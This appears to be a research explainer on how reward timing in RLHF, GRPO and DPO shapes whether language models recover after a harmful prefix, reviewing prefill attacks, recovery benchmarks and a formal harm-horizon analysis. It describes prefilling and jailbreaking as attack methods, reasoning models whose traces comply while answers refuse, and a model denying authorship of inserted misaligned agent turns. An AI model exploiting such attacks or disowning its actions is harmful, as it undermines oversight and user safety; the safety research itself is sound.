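# How Reward Timing Affects When Language Models Stop Producing Harmful Output

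## How a response is generated and how training scores it

When a language model receives a harmful request, it usually either refuses or complies, but some responses do both. Asked for an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password, a model might begin, "Sure, here's a draft. Subject: Urgent account check," and then break off with, "Actually, I can't help with this, because the email would steal someone's login." The opening words are a *harmful prefix*, the part of a response already written that has begun to supply harmful content. *Recovery* is a turn from a harmful prefix to a refusal or a safe continuation within the same response. *Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama2-Chat, a safety-trained chat model from Meta, could correct itself soon after producing unsafe text.

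Whether a model recovers, and after how many words, depends partly on how training scored responses like this one. To see why, it helps to know how a model produces text and how a training algorithm uses a judgement of that text to change the model.

### One token at a time

A model writes its response in tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each step it takes in the user's request and whatever part of the response already exists, and it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

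$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, meaning everything in the response before token $t$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

In the standard setup, the model cannot delete anything it has written. Once it has written "Sure, here's a draft", those words become input to every later step, along with the request, and the most natural continuation is a draft. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They recorded the probability that two Llama base models gave to each successive token of those responses. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then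 stayed at around 0.5, which is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do. Part of that rise probably has nothing to do with complying or refusing, since any text becomes easier to predict as its subject becomes clear. But the result fits the common observation that a model tends to continue a response in the way it began.

Researchers can use the same dependence through *prefilling*, in which they write the first words of a response and let the model continue. If those words are harmful, the model must either continue the harmful output or stop, a situation that a safety-trained model may rarely reach on its own. Researchers use prefilling both to test whether models recover from a harmful opening and to train them to do so.

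### From a judgement to a change in the model

Models learn most of their refusing in post-training, the stage after they have learned to predict text from a large corpus. A central method there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and fit a *reward model* that predicts those judgements as a number. In the last step the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm seeks the policy that maximizes

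$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average score, where the score is a *sequence-level reward*, a single number for the whole response. The second term is the *KL penalty*, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, in this case how far the model in training departs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a constraint the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

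The penalty reduces the net reward for recovery. Suppose the frozen model gives the word "Actually" a probability of 1 per cent after some harmful prefix, and training has raised this to 50 per cent. Each time the trained model writes the word there, the penalty subtracts $\beta \ln 50$, or about $3.9\beta$, from its score. With $\beta$ at 0.04 this is 0.16, which is modest against a score running from 0 to 1, but a larger $\beta$ could make the penalty outweigh the benefit of recovering. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty.

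Reinforcement learning outside language often favors earlier rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. RLHF implementations almost always set $\gamma$ to 1. Lambert explains that the score applies to the response as a whole, so discounting would shrink the credit of early tokens for no principled reason. Standard RLHF therefore has no built-in incentive to stop a harmful answer early. If a scorer gives the same score to a model that stops producing harmful output after ten tokens and to one that stops after two hundred, the reward does not favor the earlier stop.

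The adjustment itself uses a *policy gradient*. For each token that the model wrote, the algorithm computes which change in the model's parameters would make that token more likely in that position. It then multiplies the change by a number for how well things turned out:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

That number, $A_t$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the choice was than average in the same situation. Training makes the token more likely next time if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

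Training methods differ largely in how they estimate the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does it with simple statistics. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and a scorer rates each one. Every token in answer $i$ then receives the same advantage:

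$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

### One score, many tokens

The model might write four responses to the password request: an immediate refusal, which scores 1.0, a recovery after one sentence (0.6), a recovery after a long paragraph (0.4), and full compliance (0). The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39.

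In the late recovery, every token gets −0.28, so the update makes "Actually, I can't help with this", the best sentence in the response, less likely along with the harmful paragraph. The early recovery has the opposite problem, because its +0.28 makes "Sure, here's a draft" more likely. Working out which choices deserve credit or blame for a final score is the problem of *credit assignment*, and a single score leaves it entirely to the algorithm. The tokens also don't influence that score equally, because nothing the model writes past the harm horizon can change how harmful the response is judged to be.

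Averaging over many responses partly corrects this. If the model reaches the same harmful prefix many times and changes course in some responses but not others, the responses that change course will tend to score higher, and the net update will favour doing so. This requires the model to reach the prefix often and to change course at least occasionally. Lambert describes the limiting case for mathematics, where a model solves a problem every time or never, so all its answers score alike and the reward supplies no gradient. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Similarly, if a model refuses a harmful request from the first word in every sample, all its responses score equally well, and it learns nothing about what to do after a bad start.

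Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, handles credit assignment with a separate *value model* that predicts the final score at each token. A token's advantage is roughly the change in that prediction. If the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.2 as the model writes "Sure, here's a draft" and rises to 0.6 at "Actually, I can't", the opening gets −0.7 and the refusal gets +0.4. This is much closer to the desired credit assignment. But the value model must learn these intermediate predictions from scores that arrive only at the last token, which *DeepSeekMath* gives as one reason for not using one.

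### Learning from ranked pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the penalized objective above and solved it exactly. In the solution, the reward of a response equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two responses to the same prompt compete, the prompt term cancels, so developers can train the model on ranked pairs directly. The loss to minimize is

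$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\right)\right], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $s(y)$ the reward implied for a response, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round produce larger updates.

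The DPO loss depends on the gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses, not on how likely either one is. Developers commonly train the model to imitate preferred responses before DPO, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why the preferred response then often becomes less likely in absolute terms during DPO. The loss can still fall because the rejected response becomes less likely by a larger margin. A falling loss on pairs that prefer recovery therefore doesn't prove that the model now recovers more often, and developers have to sample from it to find out.

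DPO also scores the response as a whole and, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), leaves credit assignment among the tokens implicit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that the model can still learn some of this credit assignment. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so each token has its own share of the implied reward, and they prove that such shares can represent any token-by-token reward up to differences that leave the best policy unchanged. As an illustration, they altered the salary and the seniority of the position in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The shares of the altered tokens stood out, while the rest barely changed. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is a few hand-inspected summaries from one small model, and none of it concerns harm.

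The way developers build the pairs probably matters more. When two responses share their opening words, those words contribute identically to both halves of the loss and cancel. If both responses begin with the same harmful draft, and the preferred one turns away from the harm after a sentence while the other does so only after a paragraph, the update favors turning at the earlier point over continuing. If the preferred response is instead an immediate refusal, the two share no opening, and the loss pushes down the probability of every token in the late recovery, including its eventual turn.

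It also matters whether the compared texts are complete. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of human preference. In one, people prefer the sequence of actions with the larger sum of rewards. In the other, they prefer the sequence with less *regret*, meaning the one whose actions are closer to the best available. In the paper's simplest example, every step has a reward of −1. Two two-step segments therefore both sum to −2, even if one consists entirely of good moves and the other entirely of bad ones, and only regret distinguishes them. The two accounts agree on finished responses to the same prompt but can differ on fragments, since two fragments may contain equal amounts of harm when one has just begun to turn away from it and the other is about to continue.

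### Three meanings of reward timing

"Reward timing" can refer to three separate changes in training.

A *timing reward* makes the score depend on when the model recovers. A grader might subtract a little for each harmful sentence, or a dataset might rank early recoveries above late ones. The score can still be given only once, after the response has ended.

Developers can instead give reward during the response, either for each token (a *token-level reward*) or for each step, such as a sentence of reasoning (a *process reward*). *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant of GRPO in which a scorer grades every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized grades from its own step onwards. In a recovered response, the words that begin the recovery would no longer be penalized for the harm before them. But giving reward earlier does not by itself favour earlier recovery. Without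 discounting, a point adds the same amount to the total whether it is given at the tenth token or at the end, so moving it changes how easily the algorithm learns but not how the responses rank. Potential-based shaping is a formal version of this idea. Penalizing every harmful sentence as it appears does favour earlier recovery, because the total penalty grows the longer recovery is delayed.

The remaining change is to start training from harmful prefixes. This changes the situations the model is trained on and requires no reward for speed. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, propose placing harmful text at varying points in the response and training the model to return to its refusal each time.

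Experiments often combine these changes, so a reader has to separate them before attributing a result to any one. Xu and colleagues cut each of 50,000 harmful answers at four points, roughly a fifth of the answer apart, and had a safety-trained model write a recovery from each point. Adding the full harmful answer and a wholly safe one gave six ranked responses per request, and so fifteen pairs for DPO. Six pairs rank an earlier recovery above a later one, four rank a recovery above the full harmful answer, and five rank the wholly safe response above another response. The model receives no reward partway through a response, but the data combines a preference for earlier recovery with many examples of recovery from a harmful prefix. If a model trained on this data recovers more often, the examples alone might be the cause. To isolate the effect of ranking earlier recoveries higher, researchers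 would need to train a second model on the same responses without the six pairs that compare early and late recoveries.

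## Measurements of how well trained models recover from a harmful start

### Where safety training changes a model

One way to see what safety training has done is to compare a model with its earlier, untrained self, one token at a time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, did this for two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and their safety-trained chat versions. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, one whose safeguards no longer worked, write a harmful answer to each. They then gave both versions of a model the request $x$ and the first $t-1$ tokens of the harmful answer $y$, and computed how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

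$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A large divergence between the chat model's next-word predictions and those of a model with no safety training means that training has changed what the chat model would write at that point. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones, where the two models predicted much the same next words. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

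Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so the researchers forced the base Llama model to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model's rate of harmful output fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent, which suggests that much of a refusal follows from its opening words. When they instead prefilled the chat models' responses with the start of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the prefix grew longer.

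Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers rarely write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because a model that already refuses from the first word rarely produces a harmful prefix. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying how these chat models were trained.

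The front-loaded profile also appears outside safety. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu et al., 2025) compared a DPO-trained model with its starting model on 1,000 ordinary instructions and found that the divergence was high at the start and then shrank.

### Counting recoveries

Divergence measures how far a model's predictions have moved, which is only indirectly related to whether it stops. Xu and colleagues built a test called C2-Eval to count recoveries directly. It has 500 harmful requests, each with a harmful response of more than 80 tokens. The researchers cut each response after $k$ tokens, for $k$ = 10, 20 and so on up to 80, and put the fragment where the model's own answer would go. The model then continued from there 20 times, for at most 32 new tokens, and GPT-4o judged whether each continuation changed course. The score is

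$$\mathrm{Corr@}k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}} \frac{c(x, y_{\le k})}{b}$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of 500 pairs, $b$ is the number of continuations (20), and $c$ is how many of them changed course. If a model turns away in 12 of its 20 attempts at one request, that request contributes 60 per cent. The overall score averages Corr@$k$ over the eight prefix lengths.

| Model | Safety training | Corr@10 (%) | Average (%) |
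|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | RLHF | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Phi-3 Small 7B | RLHF | 95.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | RLHF | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | RLHF | 66.6 | 61.6 |
| ChatGLM4 9B | RLHF | 55.6 | 38.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 31.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | RLHF | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | none known | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | RLHF | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | RLHF | 21.0 | 10.3 |

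The models' average recovery rates range from about 10 to 96 per cent, and model size does not explain the differences. Within the Qwen2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model recovered in 85 per cent of attempts, while the model ten times larger recovered in only 18 per cent.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and found a false-positive rate of 14.6 per cent and a false-negative rate of 15.4 per cent. If those rates held for every model, one that never recovered would still score about 15, and one that always recovered would score about 85. Some scores in the table fall outside that range, so the error rates must differ between models, and the ranking of the lowest few is unreliable. But judging errors of this size can't explain the gap between 18 and 85.

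The 32-token window is a bigger limitation because it covers a sentence or two, so a model that writes another harmful paragraph before recovering counts as a failure. When Xu and colleagues allowed longer continuations for Llama2-Chat and Vicuna, both models recovered more often. Surprisingly, both also tended to recover more often when the harmful prefix was longer, perhaps because more text made the harm easier to recognize.

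Many of those late recoveries were of little use. In one example, a model explained how to siphon fuel from someone's car and only then added that stealing it is illegal. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o apply a stricter test, which counted a recovery only if the tested model turned away before completing the harmful answer. The proportion of recoveries that passed fell almost steadily as the prefix grew. A longer window thus picks up more recoveries, but some of them come after the harm horizon, when the model has already given the useful instructions.

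### Longer prefixes

Models recovered less well in later tests of harmful prefixes in the answer itself. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens from a model they had trained to comply with harmful requests. They let each tested model continue and searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". On one standard set of harmful requests, a 25-token prefix cut refusal rates from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent, even in recent models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as strongly aligned, refused less than 25 per cent of the time after a 100-token prefix. After 500 tokens, Google's Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time on any of four sets of requests.

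In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models and found that every model family was vulnerable to these attacks. Larger models were not generally more resistant.

These results are hard to reconcile with a score of 96 per cent on C2-Eval, and part of the difference must come from the tests. A search for refusal phrases misses a model that switches to safe advice without using one, while the C2-Eval judge could count a mere warning as a recovery. The harmful texts also differ, and a fluent, fully compliant answer may be harder to abandon than a clumsy one. *J-Anchor* (2026) covers 572 prefilled cases on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the successor to C2-Eval's best performer, and 383 of them, about two thirds, ended in harmful output. A recovery rate therefore depends on the prefix, window and judge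 as well as the model, so comparing rates across papers is risky.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write a reasoning trace, a passage of working, before the final answer. Such a model can turn away from harm during the trace or wait until the answer begins. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the two parts separately, using three measures:

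- The Safety-Aware Rate (SAR) is the percentage of traces with at least one sentence that recognizes the request as harmful and acts on it by refusing, stopping or redirecting. A sentence that notes the danger and goes on planning doesn't count.
- The Safety Score (SS) is the percentage of final answers that an automated judge rates as safe.
- The Deceptive Safety Alignment Rate (DSAR) is the percentage of responses in which the trace and the answer get opposite verdicts.

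For DSAR, a trace counts as safe if it contains a safety-aware sentence or if the judge finds no harm in the trace as a whole. The second route covers traces that drift towards harmless advice without ever naming the problem. With $r$ for the verdict on the trace and $s$ for the verdict on the answer, each 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the measure is

$$\mathrm{DSAR} = \Pr\left[r(y_{\mathrm{trace}}) \neq s(y_{\mathrm{answer}})\right]$$

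Five released models were tested, first normally and then with the reasoning trace prefilled with roughly 100 tokens of compliant reasoning from a weaker model. The answer itself was not prefilled. The figures below are for 313 harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark, with the normal result first and the prefilled result second. "DS" marks models that DeepSeek distilled, meaning it trained them to imitate the output of its larger R1 model.

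| Model | SAR (%) | SS (%) | DSAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 1.6 |
| Gemma4-8B | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 | 5.8 → 37.4 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 | 2.6 → 33.2 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 | 26.2 → 25.6 |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 | 23.6 → 28.8 |

Prefilling damaged the reasoning much more than the answers. In DS-Qwen3-8B, the share of traces that recognized and rejected the harm fell by 37 percentage points, while the share of safe answers fell by less than 12. GPT-oss-20B hardly changed, although its share of safe answers fell from 91.0 to 83.4 per cent on a second set of 500 requests from SafeChain.

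A model can give a safe answer after unsafe reasoning because it begins the answer separately once it closes its trace, and safety training has made refusals most likely at the start of an answer. The harmful reasoning is still in its context, but it has no half-written harmful answer to finish. This may also be why gpt-oss did so well here and so badly in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, who put the harmful text in the answer itself, though the requests and judges also differed.

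Training may widen the gap between the trace and the answer. Reinforcement learning typically scores only the final answer, so it does little to directly train the model to change course in the trace. To support this, Zhou and colleagues compared the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) for harmful and harmless requests, at the start of the trace and at the start of the answer. After the activations were projected onto two dimensions, the two groups' averages in DS-Qwen2-14B were 8.5 apart at the start of the trace and 59.1 apart at the start of the answer. But GPT-oss-20B had a similar jump, from 15.2 to 64.1, and almost no mismatch between its reasoning and its answers, so the jump alone does not produce the mismatch.

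DSAR can fall when a model becomes less safe, because a response that is harmful throughout counts as consistent. In DS-Qwen2-14B, it fell slightly under prefilling even though both traces and answers became less safe. The term "deceptive" is also too strong, since a clash between two verdicts is not evidence of an intent to deceive. SAR does not account for when a trace rejects the request, so a rejection in the last sentence scores the same as one in the first.

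The automated verdicts seem reasonably sound. Human reviewers agreed with the three-way classification that DSAR is based on in 92 of 100 cases. However, the software had flagged only 18 of the 100 cases as mismatches, and all 100 came from one model without prefilling.

### Frontier models and agents

There is little evidence on the strongest current models, and even less on deployed agents. Published work seems to contain no equivalent of Corr@$k$ for the leading companies' latest models, and no count of how many further harmful actions an agent takes before it stops. This is partly because these tests require control over the model's own turn, which many commercial services don't offer.

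The closest data come from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether models can tell that someone else wrote part of their output. One test used questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent over blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6 per cent of the time, though this measures recovery from an opinion contrary to the model's preference rather than from harmful text.

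They also gave models transcripts in which an agent had already taken seriously misaligned actions, let the models continue, and then asked whether they had written the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 denied it in 88 per cent of cases. It's unclear how much this reflected recognition that the turns weren't its own and how much it reflected reluctance to admit bad behavior. Separating the two would have required transcripts in which the model really had misbehaved, which are difficult to obtain.

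Either way, the result complicates the interpretation of every test that uses prefilling. If a model stops because the text doesn't look like its own, the test overstates how often the model would recover from a harmful start it wrote itself. Recognition probably isn't the only reason models stop, since in the preference tests Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a model detected inserted text and how often it resisted it (r = 0.08).

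### Why released models don't settle the cause

The C2-Eval table lists eight models as trained with RLHF, and their scores span the whole range from 10 to 96 per cent. We can therefore infer very little about whether a model recovers from the fact that its developer used RLHF. These models also differ in training text, safety data and size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any single reward.

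Preference data is one plausible contributor. The main experiment in *Shallow Preference Signals* trained reward models on shortened responses from three preference datasets and tested how often the models picked the better of two responses. On safety questions, a reward model trained on full responses from one dataset, Skywork, was right 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent for one trained on only the first quarter of each response. Accuracy fell more for the other two datasets at that length, from 74.2 to 67.6 per cent and from 67.3 to 60.8 per cent. With the first half of each response, accuracy for all three datasets was within about two points of the full-length result or higher.

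The same held for DPO on general instructions. A Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a standard opponent was 21.5 per cent before training, 24.9 per cent after training on full responses and 25.2 per cent after training on the first half of each response. Training on only the first quarter produced no gain.

If a refusal and a harmful answer differ from the first word on, a reward model can learn to rank them from their openings alone. Such pairs do little to teach it that a response that opens with "Sure, here's a draft" and then retracts the offer is better than one that goes on to give the draft. That would help explain poor recovery, but the experiment did not measure recovery, and accuracy on truncated text doesn't prove that a reward model trained on full responses ignores what comes after the opening.

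Even without a fault in safety training, a model may fail to recover from a harmful start because language models tend to continue a text as it began. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) blocked attention from the early part of a response to the prefilled words. In a model with no safety tuning, this reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, while blocking a comparable amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64. Because the prefix has this effect even without safety training, Kwon attributes it mainly to that general tendency. If so, a low recovery rate shows that training failed to overcome the tendency, but not whether the cause was the reward, the examples or a lack of practice from harmful prefixes.

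A model that fails to stop may still represent the text as harmful. In the cases that *J-Anchor* covers, activity associated with harmfulness stayed detectable throughout the prefix, while activity associated with refusal faded. By the end of the prefix, the refusal score averaged 0.72 when the model went on to produce harmful output and 1.66 when it did not. This is a correlation, so the weaker refusal signal could be a cause of the harmful continuation or just an early sign of it. To test whether a reward can keep that signal strong and make the model act on it sooner, researchers would need to train copies of the same model that differ only in the reward.

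## Mathematical analysis of where a whole-response reward has effect

Comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of a reward, but mathematical analysis of training can show which token choices a whole-response score influences, and how strongly. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyzes the standard objective and proves that tokens generated after the harm score is already determined receive no training signal from it. The proof is sound, but it is less clear how much it explains about real models. That depends on how the scorer treats harm after the first harmful sentence and on how often training reaches a harmful prefix.

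### How each token changes the expected harm

Young assumes a function $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ that gives every finished response a score from 0 to 1. Training minimizes $\lambda$ times the average harm plus the KL divergence from the starting model, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on harm. For an unfinished response, the conditional expected harm is

$$h_t(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t\right]$$

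This is the average score over all the ways the model might finish the response, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the model's average harm on the prompt. After the last token, $h$ equals the actual score. Each token moves the expectation by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and these moves average to zero at every step, because $h_{t-1}$ already averages over every possible next token. The *harm information* at position $t$ is the average squared move:

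$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_t^2\right]$$

The harm information at all positions sums to the total variance of the harm score, so $I_t$ is the part of that variance that arises at token $t$.

A three-token response illustrates this, if each "token" stands for a sentence. The model opens with "Sure" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5, and everything after "Sorry" is harmless. After "Sure", it gives the first step of a harmful procedure with probability 0.8 and otherwise stops for good. After the first step, it gives the second with probability 0.5 and otherwise stops.

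A *first-harm* scorer gives 1 to any response that contains a harmful step, while a *cumulative* scorer adds 0.5 for each harmful step. In a response that starts "Sure" and then gives the first step, the expected harm under the first-harm scorer rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after "Sure" and to 1 after the first step, then stays at 1 whatever comes next. Under the cumulative scorer, it rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then 0.75 at the same points, and the last token either raises it to 1 or lowers it to 0.5.

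| Choice | Chance of reaching it | First-harm: $I_t$ | First-harm: gradient | Cumulative: $I_t$ | Cumulative: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" or "Sorry" | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| First step or break off | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.06 |
| Second step or break off | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The gradient columns give the rate at which average harm rises with the log-odds of the harmful option (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$). Training pushes these log-odds down in proportion to that rate.

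### The gradient as a covariance

Those gradients come from Young's central formula:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\left(h_t,\ \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The covariance at a position is large when the tokens that a parameter change makes more likely are also the ones that raise expected harm. It is zero when every available token leads to the same expected harm.

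The formula follows from the policy gradient, which multiplies the whole harm score by the gradient of each token's log-probability. The score can be written as its average plus the sum of all the moves $\Delta_s$. When the model chooses token $t$, the average and the moves from earlier tokens are already fixed. Fixed amounts contribute nothing to the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The moves from later tokens also contribute nothing, because they average to zero whichever token the model picks at $t$. Of the terms in the score, only $\Delta_t$ therefore affects the expected gradient at token $t$.

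This is why averaging over many responses corrects GRPO's penalty on the late refusal in the password example. According to Young's derivation, that penalty is noise that cancels over enough samples. With four or even 64 samples per prompt, the noise doesn't fully cancel, so a single update may still make a good recovery less likely.

For a choice between two options the covariance reduces to a product:

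$$\text{gradient} = \Pr(\text{reach the choice}) \times p(1-p) \times \left(h_{\text{harmful}} - h_{\text{break off}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the harmful option. For the third token under the cumulative scorer, this gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05. A real model has no separate parameter for each choice, so the effect on its parameters includes a further factor, which is how much that log-odds changes when the weights change. Published explanations of why training is weak at late positions differ mainly over which of these factors is small.

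### The harm horizon depends on the scorer

Young focuses on the difference in expected harm. The *harm horizon* is the smallest position $k$ such that the first $k$ tokens fix the harm score. The first $k$ tokens fix the score exactly when $I_t$ is zero at every later position. Beyond the horizon, $h_t$ is the same whichever token the model writes. The gradient is zero there because the covariance of a constant with anything is zero.

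In the toy example, the horizon under the first-harm scorer is the second token, so a model that has given the first harmful step gets no gradient toward withholding the second. Under the cumulative scorer, the horizon moves to the third token, and withholding the second step gets a gradient of 0.05. The model and its probabilities are the same under both scorers.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scorer of the first-harm type. It defines harm so that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. The definition is modeled on safety checks in which a robot that hits an obstacle has failed, wherever it goes next. This is reasonable for certifying how often a model causes any harm, but as a training reward it would not reward a model for recovering after the first harmful sentence.

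The formal definition does not fit such scorers well, because it uses a single horizon $k$ for all responses. A response that has been safe for 300 tokens could still turn harmful at token 301, so $k$ may be as late as the last token, even though every token after a harmful sentence goes untrained. The reward can train recovery after a given prefix only if the score can still change after that prefix, and the same proof applies to each prefix separately.

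Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce safety training that affects the later parts of a response, however well they are optimized. This conclusion holds only if the early tokens determine the score, as when the scorer checks only whether a response begins with a refusal. The theorem doesn't prove that real scorers behave this way.

### When training rarely reaches a harmful prefix

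The opening words can predict harm very well even if the scorer reads the whole response. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of "Sure" in the toy example from 0.5 to 0.001. Under the cumulative scorer, a second harmful step still reduces the reward by 0.5, but the gradient on the choice at that step falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 because the model almost never reaches it.

Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so rarity alone makes the gradient small but never zero. Young's theorem gives an exact zero only when the scorer is insensitive to later text. In intermediate cases, the size of the gradient at position $t$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I_t}$. Since $I_t$ averages over the prefixes the model writes, a low value could reflect either an insensitive scorer or a prefix the model rarely writes.

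The two causes need different remedies. If developers start every training response just after the first harmful step, the cumulative scorer produces a gradient of 0.125 on the next choice, while the first-harm scorer still produces none. Training from harmful prefixes therefore works only if recovery can improve the score. A better scorer does little for a model like Llama-2-7B-Chat, which almost always refuses from the first word.

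### Rewarding recovery at every position

Young's proposed remedy changes both things at once, by adding a *recovery penalty* to the objective:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\left(1 - \pi(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\right)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$R$ is a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry" or the start of "I cannot". $Q$ is a collection of harmful prefixes that developers supply, so the model no longer has to produce them itself. The penalty at each position is the probability that the model does not begin to recover there, multiplied by the coefficient $\mu$. A $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the penalty at later positions.

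Beyond the harm horizon the harm term drops out, and each prefix poses a separate problem, in which the model weighs the gain from a higher recovery probability against the KL cost of moving away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of every recovery token by $e^{\mu\gamma^{t-1}}$ and rescales so that the total is one. If the starting model would recover with probability $p_0$, the trained model recovers with probability

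$$P^*(R) = \sigma\left(\mathrm{logit}\, p_0 + \mu\gamma^{t-1}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}\, p_0$ is the log-odds of $p_0$ and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. In other words, the penalty adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of recovery.

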